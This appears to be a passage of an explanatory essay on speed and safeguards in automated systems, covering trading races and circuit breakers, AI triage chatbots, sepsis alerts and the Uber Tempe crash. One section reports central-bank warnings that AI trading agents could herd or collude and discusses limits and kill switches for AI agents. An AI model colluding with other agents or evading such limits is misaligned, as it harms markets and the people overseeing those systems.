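Each firm earns more by buying speed, whatever the other does, so both buy it and earn 2 each. They would earn 5 each if both stayed slow.

The $10 million comes from firms whose posted prices are out of date. These firms protect themselves by widening the spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, so investors bear the cost. If the two racing firms agreed to stay slow, they would save $6 million on equipment, but investors would still pay for the prize. A reform that removed the prize would help investors, but each racing firm would lose the $2 million it earns, so the fastest firms have a reason to oppose it.

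Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data leave out orders that fail, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers obtained every message sent to the exchange for shares in 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel.

For the 100 largest companies, they found an average of 537 races a day in each company's shares, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). About 22% of trading took place in races, and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner's trade was losing money one second later.

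Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about 0.005% of what they trade, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, for which the whole spread costs about £3. They calculate that ending the races would lower the cost of trading by 17% if firms passed on their savings through narrower spreads. Extrapolating to share markets worldwide, they estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake.

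### What fast trading is good for

A firm that can quickly change its prices takes less risk by posting them, so it can offer a narrower spread. Fast trading also carries news from one market to another. When the price of S&P 500 futures changes in Chicago, funds that hold the same shares should change price too. Until they do, an ordinary investor may buy at an outdated price.

Aquilina and colleagues accept that moving from human to electronic trading clearly reduced trading costs. But most of the reduction came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. The benefits of replacing human traders are therefore weak evidence that saving another ten microseconds is useful.

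The evidence on price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect new information, is also open to interpretation. In the three days before the flash crash, when high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in one second, prices rose in the next and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues consider this consistent with sniping. But the fast traders were also trading in the right direction and may have helped prices adjust. However, an investor who plans to hold a share for years gains almost nothing if its price becomes accurate a few microseconds sooner.

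A good brake should therefore remove the wasteful part of the race, or stop a runaway program, without making prices slow to update.

### Limits on orders before they leave

The most direct safeguard is a pre-trade limit, which blocks an order before it reaches the market. Software adds the order's value to the firm's existing exposure and rejects the order if the total is too high. It can also reject orders that are unusually large, are priced far from the current price, or appear to be duplicates.

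The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have such controls. The broker must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the accident happened. Knight had checks, but they came before SMARS, which created the bad orders. A limit protects against a fault only if it comes after the last component that could cause one. The SEC suggested a simple additional control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This would have caught a program making thousands of trades for each order.

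Every check takes a little time, and a firm that loses races by ten microseconds may not want to add one if its competitors don't. A rule that applies to all brokers reduces this disadvantage. It works like an enforceable agreement in the payoff example, except that the firms use the time for safety.

A more recent accident shows how much a limit depends on whether people can override it. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. In its 2024 penalty notice, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion and let the remaining $189 billion through to a trading program. The trader had been able to dismiss a long list of warnings without reading them all. Unlike Knight's fast program, this one was designed to spread its sales over the day, so the trader had time to cancel the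 order after only $1.4 billion had been sold.

### Price bands and trading halts

An exchange sees everyone's orders, so it can respond to problems that no single broker would notice. CME's five-second pause in 2010 came from a system called Stop Logic, which looks for chains of automatic sales in which each sale lowers the price and triggers the next. If a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent at the time, the exchange stops executing trades, but traders can still place, change and cancel orders. Trading then restarts with an auction that sets a single opening price, like the one at the start of the day.

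The five-second pause was too short for a person to investigate anything. It probably worked by letting buy orders accumulate, so that more buyers were waiting when the next sale came. The pause began exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day, according to a study from the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). This timing suggests the pause helped, but one case can't show what would have happened without it.

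After the crash, US regulators introduced price bands for individual shares. A share can't trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. A separate rule stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

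Halts can also make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when an index of large companies moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On January 7 the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening and reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system after four days of use. Investors who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does, and the two limits were so close together that after the first halt investors could expect the second. Shares might have fallen that day anyway, but an exchange should leave enough room between limits for trading to settle.

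### Speed bumps and batch auctions

A speed bump delays orders by a fixed or random time. IEX, a US exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. A delay that applies equally to every message doesn't change who arrives first. IEX's delay helps because the exchange receives price changes without it, and can update some customers' orders before faster traders can exploit the outdated prices.

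Other exchanges have delayed only orders that accept an existing offer, which gives whoever made the offer time to cancel. This protects firms that post prices, but it also lets them withdraw just as an investor tries to trade. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that a delay of this kind on TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, helped firms that posted prices there but raised trading costs across the whole market. TSX Alpha introduced a minimum order size at the same time, so the delay may not explain the whole effect. Regulators have had to rule on several proposals for speed bumps, and Aquilina and colleagues report no broad consensus about which rules are appropriate.

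Budish, Cramton and Shim propose a larger change. An exchange would collect orders and hold an auction, for example every tenth of a second, instead of processing orders one by one. Everybody who trades in an auction would get the same price.

This would weaken the race because a firm with a 10-microsecond advantage benefits only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time between auctions. Firms that see the same news would also have to compete on price. In the earlier example, several rivals want shares on offer at $100.00 that are now worth $100.30. On a continuous exchange, the first to arrive pays $100.00. In an auction, they bid against each other until the price is close to $100.30, so the firm that was too slow to cancel its offer loses almost nothing.

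In a 2013 letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues add that deeper markets should be less vulnerable to small flash crashes, and that auctions allow for the fact that computers are not infinitely fast. These are predictions from theory, and the practical experience that exists doesn't settle the matter. Taiwan's stock exchange held frequent auctions for many years, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

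The brakes address different problems, as the two US accidents show:

| Brake | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Would have helped if they had capped the pace of selling or set a lowest price | Could have stopped SMARS within seconds |
| Price bands and halts | A five-second pause came just before the recovery | Would probably have missed most of the 154 stocks, whose prices moved too little |
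| Speed bumps | Too short to matter | Too short to matter |
| Batch auctions | Might have helped by attracting more standing orders | Little help: 45 minutes is 27,000 auctions per stock |

Speed bumps and batch auctions make it less profitable to be slightly faster than a rival, but they don't give people time to notice a mistake. Giving people that time requires limiting how much a system can do before a person looks at it.

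### What central banks say about AI trading agents

Officials' concern about AI in trading grew between late 2025 and late 2026. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from it yet, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly. The Bank rejected this description. Insurance Journal reported in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once.

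*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) gave the fullest account of the Bank's thinking. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond to the same events in similar ways, they could make a market fall faster. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

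Pre-trade limits can't prevent herding. Suppose 100 firms use agents built on the same model, and each firm lets its agent sell up to $50 million of shares in ten minutes. If all the agents react to one announcement, they can sell $5 billion without breaking any limits, more than the program sold in the 2010 flash crash. Breeden said the authorities were considering whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A halt would stop the sales, but the agents might reach the same conclusion when trading resumed. The pause in 2010 brought in buyers who disagreed with the sellers, but fewer traders might disagree if most of them relied on similar models.

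By November 2026, Hall was also warning that AI trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee's assessment that month considered agents at different institutions reacting to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Slowing trades down would do little against collusion, because agents can coordinate at any speed.

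These are warnings about what could happen. Breeden cited no market accident caused by an AI trading agent, and simulated trading by language models is weak evidence of how thousands of them would behave together. The older accidents are still relevant because an agent that sends orders through a broker's software can trigger the same kinds of fault.

### Which brakes would work for other AI systems

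Pre-trade limits are the easiest to copy. If a customer-service agent normally gives about $300 of refunds an hour, the company can set its payment software to refuse further refunds once they reach $2,000 in an hour, until a person approves more. The limit should be in the payment software rather than the agent's instructions, so that it still works if the agent misreads them. A company can also compare an agent's output with its input, as Knight could have done with its trading system. An agent that sends 500 emails in response to one request has almost certainly gone wrong, even if each email looks reasonable.

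Such a limit doesn't slow ordinary work, so latency pressure gives a company little reason to remove it. Requiring a person to approve every action is much slower, and Breeden thinks it is unlikely to be realistic for AI agents in finance. A limit lets the agent act quickly on small matters and saves people's attention for unusual ones. But the company has to decide in advance who responds when the agent reaches the limit, because an alert doesn't help if nobody reads it, as happened with Knight's 97 emails.

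Kill switches are useful for AI systems too, provided staff know when to use them and have the authority to do so. Knight's failed repair also shows that returning to an earlier version can be dangerous. If a company restores last month's model but keeps this month's instructions and tools, it may create a combination that nobody has tested. Disconnecting the system before restoring anything is usually safer, as long as stopping it does no harm.

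Speed bumps and batch auctions suit only systems that compete for the same thing through a shared gatekeeper. Breeden expects AI agents to buy things for consumers, and these agents could race for concert tickets or restaurant tables. A ticket seller could collect requests for ten minutes and then draw lots, so a faster agent would have no advantage. Chatbot companies also compete on speed, but no gatekeeper receives all their answers and can delay them equally, so each company has to choose its own default speed.

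Of the rules that slow markets down, trading halts are the hardest to copy in AI systems. A stock market can close for five minutes because most investors lose little by waiting, and because other traders use the pause to place orders. Halting an AI system works only if someone uses the pause and the situation doesn't get worse in the meantime. A company can safely stop, overnight, an AI agent that issues refunds, but a system advising someone with chest pain can't pause until morning.

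## Medical triage, where both haste and delay cause harm

Triage means deciding how urgently each patient needs care, usually before anyone knows what is wrong. A nurse does it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and a chatbot does it when it tells someone to rest, book an appointment or call an ambulance. Under-triage is assigning a case less urgency than it needs, and over-triage is assigning it more. An illness can get worse while the system decides, so holding every difficult case for review would harm some patients.

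### When "see a doctor in two days" is the hasty answer

A triage chatbot affects both the seconds a patient waits for a reply and the hours or days the patient waits for care. Sending someone to hospital is often a way to gather evidence, because staff can examine the patient, run a blood test, watch for changes and send the patient home if nothing is wrong. If the chatbot instead says "See a doctor in two days", those two days may pass without anyone learning more, even though the advice sounds more cautious. If the illness could become dangerous within six hours, the advice to wait is the premature answer, however long the chatbot took to produce it.

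Over-triage does harm too, partly by delaying other patients. Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot and 20 of them have an emergency. Chatbot A misses 10 emergencies and sends 10 other people to hospital needlessly. Chatbot B misses 2 and sends 98 needlessly. If a missed emergency counts as a loss of 100 and a needless visit as 5, as in the earlier triage example, A's total loss is 1,050 and B's is 690. B is better even though it makes five times as many mistakes. But B's 98 needless visits lengthen the queue, including for people with real emergencies. If the delays raised the loss from each needless visit above about 9, A would be better.

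Clinicians call it premature closure when a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. Graber and colleagues (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine and found that it was the most common single cause. A doctor can act fast without closing prematurely, for example by giving antibiotics immediately for a suspected serious infection while still looking for other explanations. Slow doctors can also make this error if they order a week of tests that all assume the first diagnosis is right.

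Language models seem prone to a similar mistake. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models on 29 standardised cases. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. This list matters a great deal in triage because urgency depends on the most dangerous plausible condition, which may not be the most likely one. For example, migraine is far more common than a bleed around the brain, but a system that considers only migraine has no basis for treating the case as urgent.

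### Sepsis alerts and the time they save

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses. Hospitals adopted software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when the risk of sepsis looks high. One widely used model came from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records.

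*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to investigate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

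The model added even less to what clinicians already knew. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the patients an alert could have helped most. They made up one in every 38 patients it flagged.

An alert can also be correct and still come too late to help. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00 p.m., the software raises an alert at 2:30, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 4:00. A researcher who compares only the last two times will credit the software with a 90-minute early warning, even though the alert did not speed up treatment.

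In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured how often Epic's model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 62% of the time when the researchers counted only predictions made before patients met the definition of sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to test or treat for sepsis, the figure fell to 47%. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that clinicians were already worried. These figures describe an older version of the model, which Epic has since revised.

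TREWS, an alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University, had better results. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals, all of whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjusting for differences between the patients. But the researchers didn't randomise response times, and clinicians may have responded sooner on well-staffed wards or to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat.

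A large randomised trial gives stronger evidence that alerts can save lives. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025), Arabi and colleagues switched on alerts in 45 Saudi hospital wards at different times, in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of death within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. The software used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, which suggests that a good response to a simple warning can matter more than a sophisticated prediction.

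Needless sepsis alerts can lead to antibiotics for patients who don't need them, and they take staff away from other patients. A hospital choosing a sepsis system should therefore measure how much sooner patients get treatment and how many alerts staff must check for each patient who benefits.

### Stroke alerts, where speed was the benefit

Some strokes happen when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot through a thin tube, a procedure called thrombectomy, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. The scan that shows the blockage may sit in a queue until a specialist opens it.

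In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested software that checks each scan for a blockage and alerts the stroke team's phones within minutes. Four stroke centres in the Houston area began using it at different times, in random order. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the software reduced the time from arrival to the start of treatment by about 11 minutes.

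The software saved time, but specialists still looked at the scan and chose the treatment, so a false alarm mainly took up a few minutes of their time. The benefit depended on having a team ready to act. If the operating room is unavailable for an hour, an alert that arrives ten minutes earlier may not help the patient. The trial is good evidence of faster treatment, but 243 patients are too few to estimate precisely how much better people recovered.

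### AI in emergency-department triage

Emergency departments commonly sort patients into five levels of urgency. Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied three US departments where nurses began to see a level recommended by a prediction model, though they could overrule it. Triage became more accurate, and patients moved through the departments faster. The researchers compared care before and after the change, so differences in staffing or the mix of patients may explain part of the improvement. Some of them had helped develop the software.

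Much of the other research compares AI with staff without letting the AI affect anyone's care. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, a 2026 review, includes two small tests of ChatGPT. After one on 30 cases, researchers judged it too unreliable to replace professionals. After another on 50, researchers found it fairly good at spotting the most urgent patients. Results from such small tests can easily differ by chance.

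*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* covers about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians' urgency level for 76% of the children, nurses for 53% and Grok 3 for 47%. Because accuracy was measured as agreement with a physician, a nurse who rated a child as more urgent than the physician did would count as wrong even if the child later became seriously ill.

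A correct diagnosis is different from a good triage decision, because a doctor who can't yet name the illness may still know that the patient needs oxygen now. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to offer a second opinion, without managing patients or deciding in real time.

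### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

When people use a chatbot at home, there is no nurse to overrule it. According to OpenAI figures reported by Mount Sinai, about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health for health information within weeks of its launch. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

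They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as blood tests or vital signs. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 16 versions of each of the 60 cases and 960 answers. Three physicians set the correct urgency using medical guidelines. Half the cases had one correct level, with these results:

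| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor in 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did worst at the two extremes of urgency, but the errors there weren't equally serious. When patients could have stayed at home, most of its mistakes were advice to book a routine appointment, and it never sent them to an emergency department. In 33 of its 64 answers to emergency cases, it told the patient to see a doctor in 24–48 hours.

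Those emergencies involved only two illnesses. One patient had an asthma attack that had lasted 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a shortage of insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health identified the asthma patient's rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but gave weight to reassuring signs, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

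More facts would not necessarily have fixed this. In the ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health always sent the patient to the emergency department when it had only the symptoms, but it gave less urgent advice in 5 of 16 answers when it also had blood results showing a mild form of the condition. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system did worse when urgency depended on how an illness was likely to develop. It made no such errors in 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions, where the danger was obvious from the start.

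Irrelevant facts also changed its responses. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a crisis-support banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal blood results. Those results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Showing crisis information takes no extra time and does little harm when it isn't needed, so a product has no reason to make the banner depend on such details.

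Reassurance from friends or relatives had a smaller effect. In cases where two levels were acceptable, it raised the share of changed answers from 3% to 13%, and nearly all of the changed answers were still acceptable.

### What the emergency figure measures

The 52% figure attracted a lot of attention, but it is based on 64 answers to 16 versions of four written cases, which provide little evidence about emergencies in general. If the physicians had accepted a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours for the asthma patient, only the ketoacidosis cases would have remained, with 5 errors in 32 answers, or 16%.

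The prompt also prevented the chatbot from asking questions. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reproduces the instructions, which required one of four letters and a confidence score. The test therefore measured the chatbot's best immediate guess and could not show whether it would otherwise have asked a good question first. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product.

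In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the study's 60 basic cases to six leading models. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested the models directly. They changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer, or both. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also sorted all the written answers into the original four triage levels.

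| Message | Form of answer | Correct on all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Asking for a letter made the models look safer here, but it had the opposite effect in a separate test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models a different asthma case 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care every time in free text and never when it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed nearly as large a difference, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A developer who tested only one format could misjudge which model was safer.

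The free-text answers were often more cautious than their scores suggest. For the ketoacidosis patient without blood results, models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones (the acids involved) immediately, getting medical care that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scoring models had to ignore these conditions and judge only the main recommendation. They placed "today" in the 24–48 hour category, so the answer counted as a missed emergency.

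Of the 720 free-text answers to the patient-style messages, 60% made the need for more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report. The share was higher in the four emergency cases, at 34 of 48 answers (71%). The researchers counted these answers by keyword search, so the percentages are approximate.

Conditional advice can work well before all the facts are known, provided it also covers patients who can't do the check. Suppose 100 people with ketoacidosis receive the advice above. Eighty test themselves and go to hospital, 15 have no meter and go because the advice tells them to, and 5 do nothing. The scoring method would count 100 failures when the real number was 5. If the advice didn't say what to do without a meter, as many as 20 people might stay at home.

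These results weaken the 52% figure, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected new answers in each format, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the scoring and how much from changes in the advice. They also withdrew the claim, from an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation rescues triage performance. The asthma case without test results was a problem in every format. A physician who reviewed some of the answers disagreed that this patient had to go to the emergency department, so the correct answer is in dispute.

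Extra reasoning didn't clearly help. In a preliminary test using a prompt with instructions to think like a frontline clinician, Claude Opus 4.6 got 86.7% of cases right without extended thinking and 81.7% with it, mainly because extended thinking led to more over-triage. The difference was only three cases in a single run. The prompt also included an instruction to judge separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed care, which seems sensible for any triage system.

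Results with real users are more worrying. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* summarises the British experiment that included the two headache messages. Chatbots that received the full scenarios identified 95% of the conditions and recommended the right course of action 56% of the time. When members of the public described the same scenarios in their own words, the figures fell to 34% and 44%, no better than for people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. A test that supplies every fact in one message can't detect harm caused by details patients leave out, even if it lets the model answer freely.

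Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test in which the chatbot can ask questions and receive scripted answers. The scripts should also include patients who don't know the answer or stop replying. The test could then measure how long each patient took to reach suitable care.

Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. The cases and scoring were different, so these figures aren't comparable with the 52%, but the gap between the models is large enough to matter to anyone choosing one.

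### A system that investigates before it commits

Microsoft's MAI-DxO addresses the related problem of choosing questions and tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft published the main results in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version in detail.

"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated investigations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The AI system or a physician can then ask questions, order tests or give one final diagnosis. A second language model has the full case file and provides findings only on request. If the file doesn't contain the result of a requested test, this model generates a plausible one, so that missing results don't reveal which tests matter.

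MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. The second chooses tests that best distinguish between those diagnoses. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth questions expensive tests, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. After each discussion, the group asks more questions, orders up to three tests, or commits to a diagnosis if its certainty exceeds a threshold.

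MAI-DxO includes a simulated doctor who argues against the leading diagnosis, which directly guards against premature closure. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a simulated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, considered poisons available in the hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795.

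On average, MAI-DxO improved on o3 mostly by lowering costs. In the 2025 tests, o3 alone got 78.6% of the cases right at $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO got 81.9% right at $4,735, and a version with a budget got 79.9% right at about $2,400. Much of o3's extra testing therefore added little. Weaker models tended to make the opposite mistake, considering too few diagnoses and never ordering the tests that would have revealed the others.

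The 2026 results compare MAI-DxO with physicians more fairly than the 2025 study did, which exaggerated the system's advantage by barring physicians from looking anything up. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the very hard cases correctly. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency-department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would often bring in specialists for the hardest cases.

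A certainty threshold is a simple stopping rule, but it can end an investigation too early or too late. Suppose a system commits to an answer once it is 90% sure. If it rates a headache as 95% likely to be a migraine and 5% likely to be a bleed, it will stop, although a scan could save the patient's life. If it is split evenly between two infections that need the same antibiotic, it will keep investigating when treatment could already begin. The value-of-information calculation avoids both mistakes because it is based on what the next result could change. As with the triage chatbot, a stricter threshold for ruling out danger would help, provided the system's probabilities are accurate.

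### What simulated cases leave out about time

In these simulations, the patient's condition doesn't change while the system investigates, and a test that would take two days in a hospital returns its result at once. Nori and colleagues use money as a rough substitute for several practical burdens, including waiting time. But a test's price often doesn't reflect its delay. Growing bacteria from a blood sample is fairly cheap and can take more than a day, while a scan may cost far more and produce a result within an hour.

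Suppose a system can order three $100 tests one after another, each taking four hours, or a single $1,500 scan that takes half an hour. The three tests do better on the benchmark because they cost $300 in total. If each hour of delay does harm equivalent to $500, the total becomes $6,300 for the three tests and $1,750 for the scan. Running the three tests at the same time would reduce their total to $2,300. MAI-DxO can order tests together, but the benchmark does not count the eight hours this would save.

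The simulation also leaves out treatment. Doctors often give fluids, oxygen or antibiotics while they wait for results, which can make a longer investigation safe. A system that can only ask, test or diagnose never has to decide whether the patient needs treatment before more tests. It can score well on the final diagnosis even if a real patient would have died before the last result arrived.

The hard cases also can't show how often the system would raise false alarms, because none of the patients is healthy or has a minor illness. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and they say a practical system would have to consider, among other things, delays in getting results during acute illness. A hospital that wanted to use such a system for triage would need to test it on ordinary patients, with realistic waiting times and the option of starting treatment early.

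Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments. EconoTimes does not give a start date. If the researchers also record when each assessment was ready, when test results arrived and when treatment began, they could find out whether a more accurate diagnosis would have come soon enough to help.

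## Handing over to a person or a safe default action

A system that isn't ready to decide still needs a default action, and holding back is safe only if that action is safe. An accounting agent that delays leaves a payment unsent, while a car may continue at 43 miles an hour if its driving software delays.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

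| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
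| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; warning sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

Each time its classification of the woman changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its design also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software took 4.4 of the available 5.6 seconds to detect an emergency.

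Uber had programmed the car to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require hard braking. During this "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber reasonably wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. But the software didn't warn the operator when the delay began.

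After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver to do anything useful. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent this crash. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking at the software's maximum rate from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to between 18 and 35 mph, depending on how quickly the braking built up. Earlier, gentler braking would have worked much better. The car was about 100 metres away when the software first recorded an unknown object. If the car had then slowed at about 2 metres per second squared, as a driver does for a red light, it would have been almost stationary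 by the point of impact, and the woman would have had several more seconds to cross. Slowing for every unidentified object would make the car impractical, but the software could have slowed for objects whose classification kept changing.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months earlier, and it had disabled the car's original emergency braking system while its own software was driving. Uber was therefore relying on a single person during the one-second delay, and attention tends to drift when someone has little to do for most of a trip.

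Uber later removed the delay, kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. It also put a second person back in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so that result doesn't show how the software would behave at 45 mph.

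### Choosing what happens during the wait

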